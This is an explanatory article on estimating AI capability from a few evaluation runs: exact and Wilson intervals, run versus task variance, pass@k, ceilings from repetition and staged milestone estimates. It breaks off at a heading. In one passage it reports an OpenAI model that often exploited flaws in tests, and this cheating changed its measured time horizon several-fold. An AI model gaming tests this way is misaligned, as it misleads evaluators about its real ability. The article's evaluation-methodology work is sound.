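# Estimating an AI system's capability from a few unrepresentative runs and expert inference

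## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as repair a fault in a large program or break into a company's network. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is safe to release, and governments, regulators and customers use them to check developers' claims. These decisions often depend on one number, such as the share of attempts in which the system completes a task. That number is an estimate, and sometimes a poor one, because evaluators may have only a handful of attempts, made with weaker tools or on tidier tasks than in the situation the decision concerns. They then have to supplement these results with what experts infer from other evidence. Evaluators disagree about how to do this, and some doubt that a single number is worth reporting.

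### Terms

A run is one complete attempt by an AI system at one task. Evaluators score each run as a success or a failure unless stated otherwise. The success rate is the probability that a given system, in a given set-up, completes a given task in one run. Evaluators can't observe this rate directly, so they estimate it from runs. The capability figure is the single number they finally report.

The definition includes the set-up because a language model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, evaluators place it in a harness (also called a scaffold), software that prompts the model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a command line. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, budget or training to bring out a system's full ability.

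Some capability figures summarise many tasks at once. The best known is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a fitted curve predicts that a system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure and put the 50% horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, at around 110 minutes. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though readers often take it for the time a system can work unsupervised. Systems are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure normally comes with a range. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

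Direct evidence is the results of the system's own runs on the task, or kind of task, being estimated. Anything else that bears on the estimate is indirect evidence, including scores on other tests, the results of similar systems, trends over time, and expert judgement. Evaluators gather expert judgement through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates together with their uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this process as often both costly and slow. Indirect evidence is sometimes more informative than direct evidence. For example, an evaluator can learn more from a model's scores on ten related tests than from three runs in a harness that keeps crashing.

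### Why evaluators end up with few runs

Long tasks are expensive, which limits how many times evaluators can run them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take humans about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model attempted it ten times, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. For some older models, AISI made 15 runs at budgets up to 10 million tokens but only five at the full 100 million. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR allowed up to $10,000 per run in compute and operating costs for a task of speeding up the training of a small language model. Twenty runs of one model on that task would cost $200,000 if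 each used the full allowance.

Evaluators also have little time, at least before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks; AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a list of access periods in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. An AI system compiled the list and its publisher only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. A METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory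 finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and human reviewers then have to check suspicious successes.

Even an evaluator with time and money may run out of tasks. The version of the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 31 should take a human eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR, called building tasks and timing humans on them "super expensive".

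This scarcity matters most for the strongest models. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, a suite brackets a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR's November 2026 update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These additions ease the shortage, but the update's full title, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

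### Three targets that are easy to confuse

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts. If capability on that task means the chance of success in one attempt, the right estimate is 30%.

But someone who can try again wants to know the probability of at least one success in several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

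1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, this comes to about 97%. So 30% and 97% can both accurately describe the same model on the same task. Which figure matters depends on the consequences of failure. A firm that gives the model a piece of work and cannot easily check the result cares about the success rate on one attempt. An attacker may be able to retry until something works, though perhaps not against a network where the first failure sets off an alarm. AISI's range doesn't penalize setting off alarms, so its ten attempts don't show how many a real attacker would get.

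The formula also goes wrong when evaluators apply it to an average over different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its average success rate was 50%, the formula would predict at least one success in ten attempts on 99.9% of these tasks. The true share would be closer to two-thirds if the model can't do the tasks it always failed.

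Another target is success under the best elicitation, meaning the success rate the system would have with the best available harness, prompts, budget and perhaps extra training. It is often the target that matters for a release decision, since users may build better tools than the evaluator had. Extra attempts with a poor harness don't measure it. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it, so 30% is probably too low as an estimate of what the model could do in one attempt with a larger budget. The estimate must also refer to a single version of the model. AISI recorded six successes in ten attempts when it tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview.

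### Four sources of error

Once the target is settled, an estimate can still miss it in four ways.

Results vary by chance from run to run. A system with a true success rate of 30% will succeed exactly once in ten runs about 12% of the time, and exactly five times about 10% of the time.

A capability estimate depends partly on which tasks happened to be picked. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR revised its task suite and moved to new testing software. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to noise in the runs.

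Unrepresentative test conditions can bias the estimate. For example, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model does better on them than it would against a well-defended company.

Expert judgement can introduce error when experts misread the question. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had to discard the answers of two cybersecurity experts for this reason in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

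Chance between runs and chance in the choice of tasks both produce variance, the spread of an estimate caused by which runs or tasks the evaluator happened to observe. Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only the part that comes from the runs. The GPT-5 pattern allows a rough calculation of how much that is worth. Assume that the model succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results were mixed. With *n* tasks and *k* runs on each, the variance of its average score is then

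(1/6)/*n* + (1/12)/(*nk*).

The left-hand term comes from the choice of tasks, so repeating runs doesn't change it. Going from one run per task to six multiplies the computing bill by six but shrinks the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) by only about 15%. Running six times as many different tasks once each would cost the same and shrink it by about 59%, if that many tasks were available. A figure about one named task has no error from task sampling unless readers take that task to represent others like it.

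Bias is error in one direction that more runs do not remove. A weak harness lowers the measured success rate, while an undefended target or a tidy, automatically scored task tends to raise it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that forecasts built on time-horizon charts greatly overestimate the length of research task that systems can manage in practice. Scoring rules can matter as much as tools, and more runs do not settle which rule to use. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often exploited flaws in the tests, the 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

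More runs don't directly correct expert error, but they do let others check experts' predictions publicly. In the study by Murray and colleagues, experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from a language model, given the hardest test task that the model could solve. Even setting aside misreadings, their estimates varied widely.

### An example with four runs

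Suppose an evaluator gives a new model a software task that would take a skilled person a week. The evaluator has time for four runs, in a weak harness, and the model succeeds in one. A panel of experts, who have seen the model's scores on other tests, estimates that with good tools it would succeed at the task 60% of the time. The evaluator must decide what success rate to report.

Suppose the decision depends on how often the model would complete this task in a single attempt with good tools. One success in four runs gives an estimate of 25%, but that estimate is imprecise and is for the weak harness. A model with a true success rate of 10% would produce exactly one success in four runs 29% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for a model with a true rate of 50%, so the result barely helps distinguish between them. Even a true rate of 60% would produce it 15% of the time. The panel's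 estimate of 60% is for the right conditions, but nobody has observed the model attempting this task with good tools, so the estimate rests on other tasks and the experts' sense of how far those results carry over.

There are at least five views on what to do.

The most familiar approach is to run the system repeatedly, report what it did, and make more attempts where the result is too imprecise. METR does this with six runs per task, and AISI does it with repeated attempts at simulated attacks. Another approach is to test the task in stages with expert help, so that an early failure doesn't hide what the system could have done later. AISI uses stages without expert help, counting how many steps the system completes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

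Other researchers would have experts infer the figure from indirect evidence. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the risk-research organisation SaferAI, do this. So does *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for which nine cybersecurity experts gave best guesses and ranges based on benchmark scores. Still others would combine both kinds of evidence in one explicit calculation, with a stated weight for each. Murray and colleagues partly do this, using a statistical fit that gives less weight to expert estimates where the experts disagree more.

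The remaining option is to state a bound instead of a figure. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It treated none of its time-horizon numbers for the model as robust, and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

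## The case for relying on repeated runs

In the four-run example, an evaluator who takes this view would report one success in four, publish how far chance could have moved that result, and run the model again if the range is too wide to use. The main argument is that runs are the only evidence about a system that doesn't depend on someone's opinion. People still choose the tasks and write the scoring rules, but after that their expectations don't affect whether the model completes the task.

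Chance error is also easier to handle than expert error. Evaluators can calculate its likely size from the runs, and they know how quickly more runs will shrink it. Nobody has a comparable formula for the error of an expert panel. Outsiders with access to the model can also repeat the runs, which offers a way to settle disputes about the result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats evaluations as experiments and recommends that evaluators publish a standard error beside every score, as researchers in other sciences do.

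### What a handful of runs can establish

Suppose that a system completes a task with probability *p* in each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of exactly *c* successes in *m* runs is then

C(*m*, *c*) × *p*^*c* × (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *c*),

where C(*m*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* runs out of *m*. This is the binomial distribution.

An evaluator has the reverse problem, since the number of successes is known and *p* is not. The usual exact solution, the Clopper-Pearson interval, keeps every value of *p* under which the observed result would not be too surprising. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the value at which *c* or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which *c* or fewer would. With one success in four runs, the lower limit solves

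1 − (1 − *p*)^4 = 0.025,

which gives 0.6%. The upper limit solves

(1 − *p*)^4 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)^3 = 0.025,

which gives 81%. If evaluators always calculated intervals like this, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the interval runs from about 1% to 81%, so it rules out very little.

Ten runs help, but they still leave a wide range of plausible success rates. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which gives a confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten, which gives 26% to 88%.

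Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, can be used to check whether the model improved between the two checkpoints. If the nine successes in 20 attempts were divided at random between the checkpoints, the split would be at least as uneven as the observed one about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37, where *p* now means the test's result and not a success rate). These counts alone therefore don't show an improvement, but they don't show that the checkpoints are equally capable either, because ten attempts each would usually miss even a large difference. If the true rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, an evaluator would need 40 to 50 attempts by each checkpoint, depending on the test used, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

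AISI also had evidence from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, Fisher's test gives *p* of about 0.21. Neither result is convincing alone, but both favor the newer checkpoint. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as did the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. This tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable, since their true rates could still be far apart.

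A wide interval can still be enough for a decision. If a government wanted to restrict any model with more than a 5% chance of completing the attack in one attempt, three successes in ten attempts would put the whole interval above that threshold. Failures are less informative, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 31%. It would take 72 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%.

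### Why the usual error bars fail on small samples

Most published error bars use a simpler method. They take the observed success rate *r* and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors:

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*).

This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller recommends it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it fails when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The results discussed above show how:

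| Result | Exact interval | Wilson interval | CLT interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1% to 81% | 5% to 70% | −17% to 67% |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |
| 0 in 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0% |

The CLT interval for one success in four includes negative success rates, which are impossible. After ten failures in ten runs, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed. This happens because the formula estimates the spread from the observed success rate, and a rate of zero gives a spread of zero.

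Less visible failures matter more in practice. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. Bootstrapping also did badly. It estimates the spread by repeatedly resampling the observed results, so it can't produce a success when the data contain none.

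Bowyer and colleagues don't favour the exact interval, however. They consider it wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval instead:

[*r* + *z*²/(2*m*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*m* + *z*²/(4*m*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*m*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. It avoids the zero-width problem by calculating the spread from each candidate value of the true rate, not from the observed one. The choice between the two depends on whether the evaluator would accept somewhat wide intervals in return for guaranteed coverage. An evaluator deciding whether a model is dangerous may well want the guarantee.

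They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior (a distribution describing what the evaluator believed before the runs) and updates it with the results. With a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, one success in four runs gives an interval from 5% to 72%. A flat prior adds very little opinion to the estimate, and in this case the interval is close to Wilson's. Those who want to combine both kinds of evidence propose putting information from other tests into the prior.

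Miller applies the central limit theorem (CLT) to tests with many questions and calculates that a new test would need about 1,000 questions to reliably detect a three-point difference between two models. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method at that size and object to it only for smaller samples. Their objection is correct for evaluators with four or ten runs.

### More runs or more tasks

Evaluators often want to estimate how well a model does on a kind of task, such as week-long software projects, by testing it on a few examples. The error then comes partly from the runs and partly from the choice of tasks, as in the GPT-5 calculation.

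Suppose an evaluator draws *T* tasks at random from a large pool and makes *m* runs on each. The system's true success rate differs from task to task, with variance *τ*² across the pool. The average of *T* randomly drawn true rates therefore has variance *τ*²/*T*. But the evaluator sees only observed rates. A single run on a task with true rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *m* runs on it has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Averaging over *T* tasks divides this by *T* again. The chance errors of the runs average out to zero whichever tasks the evaluator drew, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

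variance of the average score = *τ*²/*T* + (average of *p*(1 − *p*))/(*Tm*).

The earlier calculation for GPT-5 is a special case. With true rates of 0%, 50% and 100%, each on a third of the tasks, *τ*² is 1/6 and *p*(1 − *p*) averages 1/12.

Only the right-hand term contains *m*. Suppose that true rates have a standard deviation of 0.35 across tasks and that *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.12. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then:

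| Tasks | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 0.166 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 0.117 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.078 |

Going from 8 to 100 runs on the same five tasks costs more than twelve times as much and barely changes the error. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at 0.157. Doubling the number of tasks helps far more, and 40 runs on 40 different tasks give less than half the error of 40 runs on five tasks. So repeating runs is often a poor way to estimate capability on a kind of task, and supporters of repeated runs should spend the money on new tasks where they exist. However, building a new task may cost much more than running an existing one again.

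Some repetition is still worthwhile when tasks are scarce. Miller works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that *τ*² is 1/12 and *p*(1 − *p*) averages 1/6. In that case, a second run on each question cuts the variance by a third, and six runs cut it by five-ninths, while no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds. METR's six runs per task would achieve most of the possible reduction in such a case.

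Evaluators can easily miss the task error if they treat every run as separate evidence. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs each in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The average success rate is 48% however they calculate it, but the standard error is 2.5 percentage points if they count the 400 runs as independent and 7.3 if they account for the tasks. With more runs, the incorrect standard error keeps shrinking towards zero while the correct one levels off.

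The same mistake arises when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups and 0.44 points before.

The right formula depends on the claim. Evaluators need to allow for task choice if the claim is about attacks on corporate networks, but not if it is only about The Last Ones. Runs on a single network can't show how much success rates vary between networks. The formula that allows for task choice also assumes that tasks are drawn at random. In practice, evaluators build the tasks they have the resources to build, or try to choose a representative subset, and either could make the error larger or smaller than the formula gives.

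### How much results vary between runs

Single runs remain common, even for widely reported scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the error this practice can introduce. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI system has to fix a reported fault in real software and automated tests check the fix. They ran three models in two harnesses at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word fragment. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

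For every combination, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in one harness at its recommended temperature. If one developer reported the best pass and another reported the worst, they would appear to have different models.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. At zero, a model always picks the most likely next fragment of text, so in theory repeated runs should be identical. Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in the same harness. Parallel computation and the grouping of requests can cause rounding differences that change a fragment, and everything the model produces afterwards depends on that fragment. In one pair of runs Bjarnason and colleagues examined, the model's output was identical for the first 93 fragments and then differed slightly in wording.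 In one run, the model went on to search a particular file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Lowering the temperature can also change the capability that evaluators are trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks in one harness at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. This result supports Miller's advice that evaluators not lower the temperature merely to reduce noise.

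Evaluators can use these measurements to plan how many passes to run. At the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, an evaluator needs about nine full passes per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference, and 36 for a one-point difference. Nine passes through 500 tasks is 4,500 runs per system. Large differences take far fewer passes to detect, and a ten-point gap usually shows up in a single pass.

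The ten passes all used the same 500 tasks, so their spread contains only the error from runs. The variance formula gives a rough estimate of the error from the choice of tasks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in its other harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If the 500 tasks were a random sample from a larger pool, these figures would imply a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of tasks as well. More passes would reduce only the error from runs.

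### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators can also use repeated runs to estimate two probabilities that an average success rate does not show. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed, which matters to a company that wants to leave a routine job to a model.

If a system succeeds in *c* of *m* runs on a task, the standard estimates are

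pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where *k* is at most *m*, and C(*a*, *k*) counts as zero if *k* is larger than *a*. The fraction in the upper formula is the share of all possible groups of *k* observed runs that contain only failures. The fraction in the lower one is the share that contain only successes. For a test with many tasks, evaluators calculate these figures for each task and then average them. As the GPT-5 example showed, putting the average success rate into a formula for repeated attempts can give a badly wrong answer.

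Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs, which gives a pass@5 of 92% and a pass^5 of zero, since five successes can't come from a set that contains three. The simpler formulas, which treat the observed 30% as the true rate, give 83% and 0.2%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^*k* on average, and the standard estimate of pass^5 is indeed lower here. But the choice of formula matters less in this case than the shortage of runs. If the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, the true chance of at least one success in five could be from 29% to over 99%.

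With ten runs on each of 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues could estimate both figures much better:

| Model and harness | Pass^5 | Single attempt | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solves about half the tasks at least once in five attempts, but fewer than a sixth of them in all five. The largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one, across the 12 combinations, was 24.9 points.

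Retrying helps in other kinds of work too. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 106 office tasks in real business applications, such as approving an expense claim in one program and recording the payment in another. Across four models, the best of three attempts scored roughly eight points higher than a single attempt, on a scale that gives partial credit. Some models gained much more than others, so two models with the same single-attempt score could suit quite different uses, and an evaluator who ran each task only once could not tell.

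### Whether repetition can find a ceiling

A system that fails a task ten times might succeed on the eleventh attempt. By running it many times, evaluators can try to estimate the point at which further attempts stop producing new solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI attempted this with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare and even one correct answer is evidence that the system can solve the problem.

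In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI tested GPT-5 in 32 runs on 290 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, which exclude the hardest tier. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, falling from 5.4 percentage points (one run to two) to 1.5 (16 runs to 32). Extrapolating this pattern, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would not get past 50%, however many runs it made.

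As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This rules out that many of the unsolved problems needed only a few more attempts, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could never solve them. For any one of these problems, 132 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.8%. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

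Pooling these runs with 95 others by various models raised the share of problems solved at least once to 57% (165 of 290). Epoch AI estimated that even unlimited runs of all these models would solve less than 70% of the problems. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other run solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, contributed 14 such problems. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because ChatGPT Agent was the only system that could search the web. Adding web search may therefore have increased the number of problems solved more than many repeated runs without it.

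Later models went well past this ceiling. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems from Tier 4, the hardest tier. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different problems, but a model that scores this high on Tier 4 is very likely to score above 70% on the easier tiers. The estimate concerned the models of October 2025, so the later result doesn't refute it, but it does mean that such a ceiling is a poor guide to what the next model will do.

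Errors in the test may also have caused part of the ceiling. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for an error rate of 10%. Its later update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong every time, and repeated runs make the failure look like a firm limit on its ability.

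### Runs under the wrong conditions

The main objection to relying on runs is that repetition gives a precise result only for the conditions tested. Suppose the evaluator in the four-run example did 400 runs in the weak harness and the model succeeded in 100. The exact interval would shrink to between 21% and 30%. The panel's estimate of 60% could also be right, because the panel was estimating success with good tools. A reader who saw only the narrow interval might well base the decision on the wrong figure.

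Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about tasks, arguing that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of them. Repetition also does not reveal errors in the set-up. Epoch AI intended to use GPT-5's "high" reasoning setting, but a software fault caused all 32 runs to use "medium". The effect was probably small, since the two settings scored 27% and 25% in its standard harness. But the runs were consistent enough to produce a smooth curve, and nothing in that curve would have revealed the mistake.

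Supporters of repeated runs reply that evaluators should run better tests. Evaluators can improve a weak harness, or add defenders to a simulated network that has none. AISI is taking this approach and plans to use networks with active monitoring, software that detects intrusions on individual machines, and defenders who respond during the attack.

The reply is good where evaluators can make such improvements. If the panel is right about good tools, the weak harness in the example causes an error of 35 points, which more runs with that harness would not reduce. Ten runs with good tools would have a standard error of about 15 points, so they would give a better estimate than thousands of runs with bad tools.

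But better tests take time, which outside evaluators rarely have before a release. They also can't test every condition that matters, since nobody can let a model attack real companies to see how it would do. Changing the conditions also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks to follow progress over time, even though it knows the limit understates what the newest models can do.

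If the decision is due before the better test is ready, the evaluator in the example can report a 25% success rate in the weak harness, with an interval from 1% to 81%. The decision depends on the success rate with good tools, which this approach does not estimate.

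## The case for testing a task in stages with expert help

The evaluator in the example saw one success in four runs, but on harder tasks there may be none. A system with a 1 in 500 chance of success needs 500 runs on average to succeed once. METR allowed $10,000 per run on one of its tasks, and at that rate 500 runs could cost $5 million.

Supporters of staged testing think evaluators in this position should stop waiting for full successes. A system that almost never completes a whole task may still complete each part often enough to measure. The evaluator can measure how often the system completes each part, or how much help it needs to do so, and compute the success rate for the whole task. In this approach, experts divide the task into stages, write the solutions from which later stages start, and give the help, but they don't state a probability themselves.

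In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method of each kind for testing dangerous capabilities. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) then compared both methods' estimates with success rates measured in full runs.

### Multiplying the stages

The milestone method treats a task as a chain of *n* stages that the system must complete in order. The probability of completing the task is then

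P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the system completes stage 2, given that it has completed stage 1. To estimate the factor for stage 3, the evaluator puts the system in the position it would be in after stage 2 and counts how often it gets through stage 3. The starting position can come from an expert's solution to the earlier stages or from one of the system's own successful attempts at them.

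Suppose a task has three stages, and the system succeeds in 5, 4 and 2 of ten attempts at each, respectively. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%. If that is the true rate, there is a 29% chance that 30 full runs would all fail.

Full runs are inefficient here because they give the least information about the hardest stage. Of 30 full runs, on average 15 would reach stage 2 and only six would reach stage 3. Ten attempts at each stage take about as much work as ten full runs, if the stages are equally long and failed runs continue to the end. The estimate from ten full runs has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points and would be zero 66% of the time. The staged estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, about the same as 30 full runs, and would be zero only 11% of the time. The staged estimate is still imprecise, with a rough 95% range from 1% to 19%.

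Højmark and colleagues prove that *N* attempts at each stage never give a larger variance than *N* full runs. Their proof uses an approximate formula, but the result also holds exactly. If the stages have success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, whose product is *p*, and the evaluator's estimates of them are independent, the variance of the staged estimate is

*p*² × [(1 + (1/*p*₁ − 1)/*N*) × … × (1 + (1/*p*ₙ − 1)/*N*) − 1].

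For full runs, the expression in square brackets is (1/*p* − 1)/*N*. The full-run and staged expressions both equal 0 when 1/*N* is 0, and 1/*p* − 1 when 1/*N* is 1. Between those points, the full-run expression is a straight line in 1/*N*, while the staged one curves upwards, so it is never larger. The reduction in variance grows as success becomes rarer. In the three-stage example, the staged variance is about a third of the variance from ten full runs. With two stages that the system passes 5% of the time each, and 100 attempts at each, it is about a tenth of the variance from 100 full runs.

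### When the stages are not the only route

The multiplication is correct only if every successful run goes through every stage in order. Suppose the 4% is right for the planned route, but in another 6% of full runs the system finds a shortcut that skips stage 2. The true success rate is then 10%, and more attempts at each stage will only make the 4% more precise. Overlooking shortcuts always biases the estimate downwards, which is dangerous if the evaluator wants to know whether a system could do harm.

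Tasks can often be solved by more than one route. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where it could be sensible to tackle any of several faults first, and any fixed order rules out valid solutions. They expect this problem to get worse as tasks become more complex.

The starting point chosen for each stage can bias the estimate in either direction. An expert's tidy solution to stage 1 may make stage 2 easier than the system's own work would have, or harder if the system handles unfamiliar code badly. Starting from the system's own successes avoids this, but if only a few attempts pass stage 1, every later attempt starts with whatever flaws those few contain.

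The method works best on tasks that can be done in only one way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a disk-moving puzzle and gave the model the strategy in the prompt, so every position had one known correct move. The researchers could therefore measure the success rate on a random sample of moves and use it to predict the success rate and cost of the whole task before attempting it. The error rate per move has to be measured very precisely for such a prediction, because an even chance of making a million moves without a mistake requires a rate below about 0.7 per million.

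Some evidence suggests that more ordinary tasks behave like chains too. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time explains METR's results well. The success rate on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. Ord thinks this pattern suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If the pattern held generally, a system with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks would complete an eight-hour task once in 256 attempts on average, and evaluators could calculate this without running the longer task. Ord leaves open whether the pattern holds outside METR's tasks.

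An average pass rate over steps can't replace separate rates for each stage. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of programming tasks in which the system keeps building on its own code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed the whole task in 18.5% of its runs. For a given step pass rate, the completion rate depends on how failures cluster. A system that passes every step in half its runs and none in the other half passes 50% of steps and completes 50% of tasks. A system with an independent 50% chance at each of five steps also passes half its steps, but completes about 3% of tasks. Evaluators most need an alternative to counting successes on tasks of this kind, since 38 of the 69 in the test were not completed by any model.

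### Measuring help

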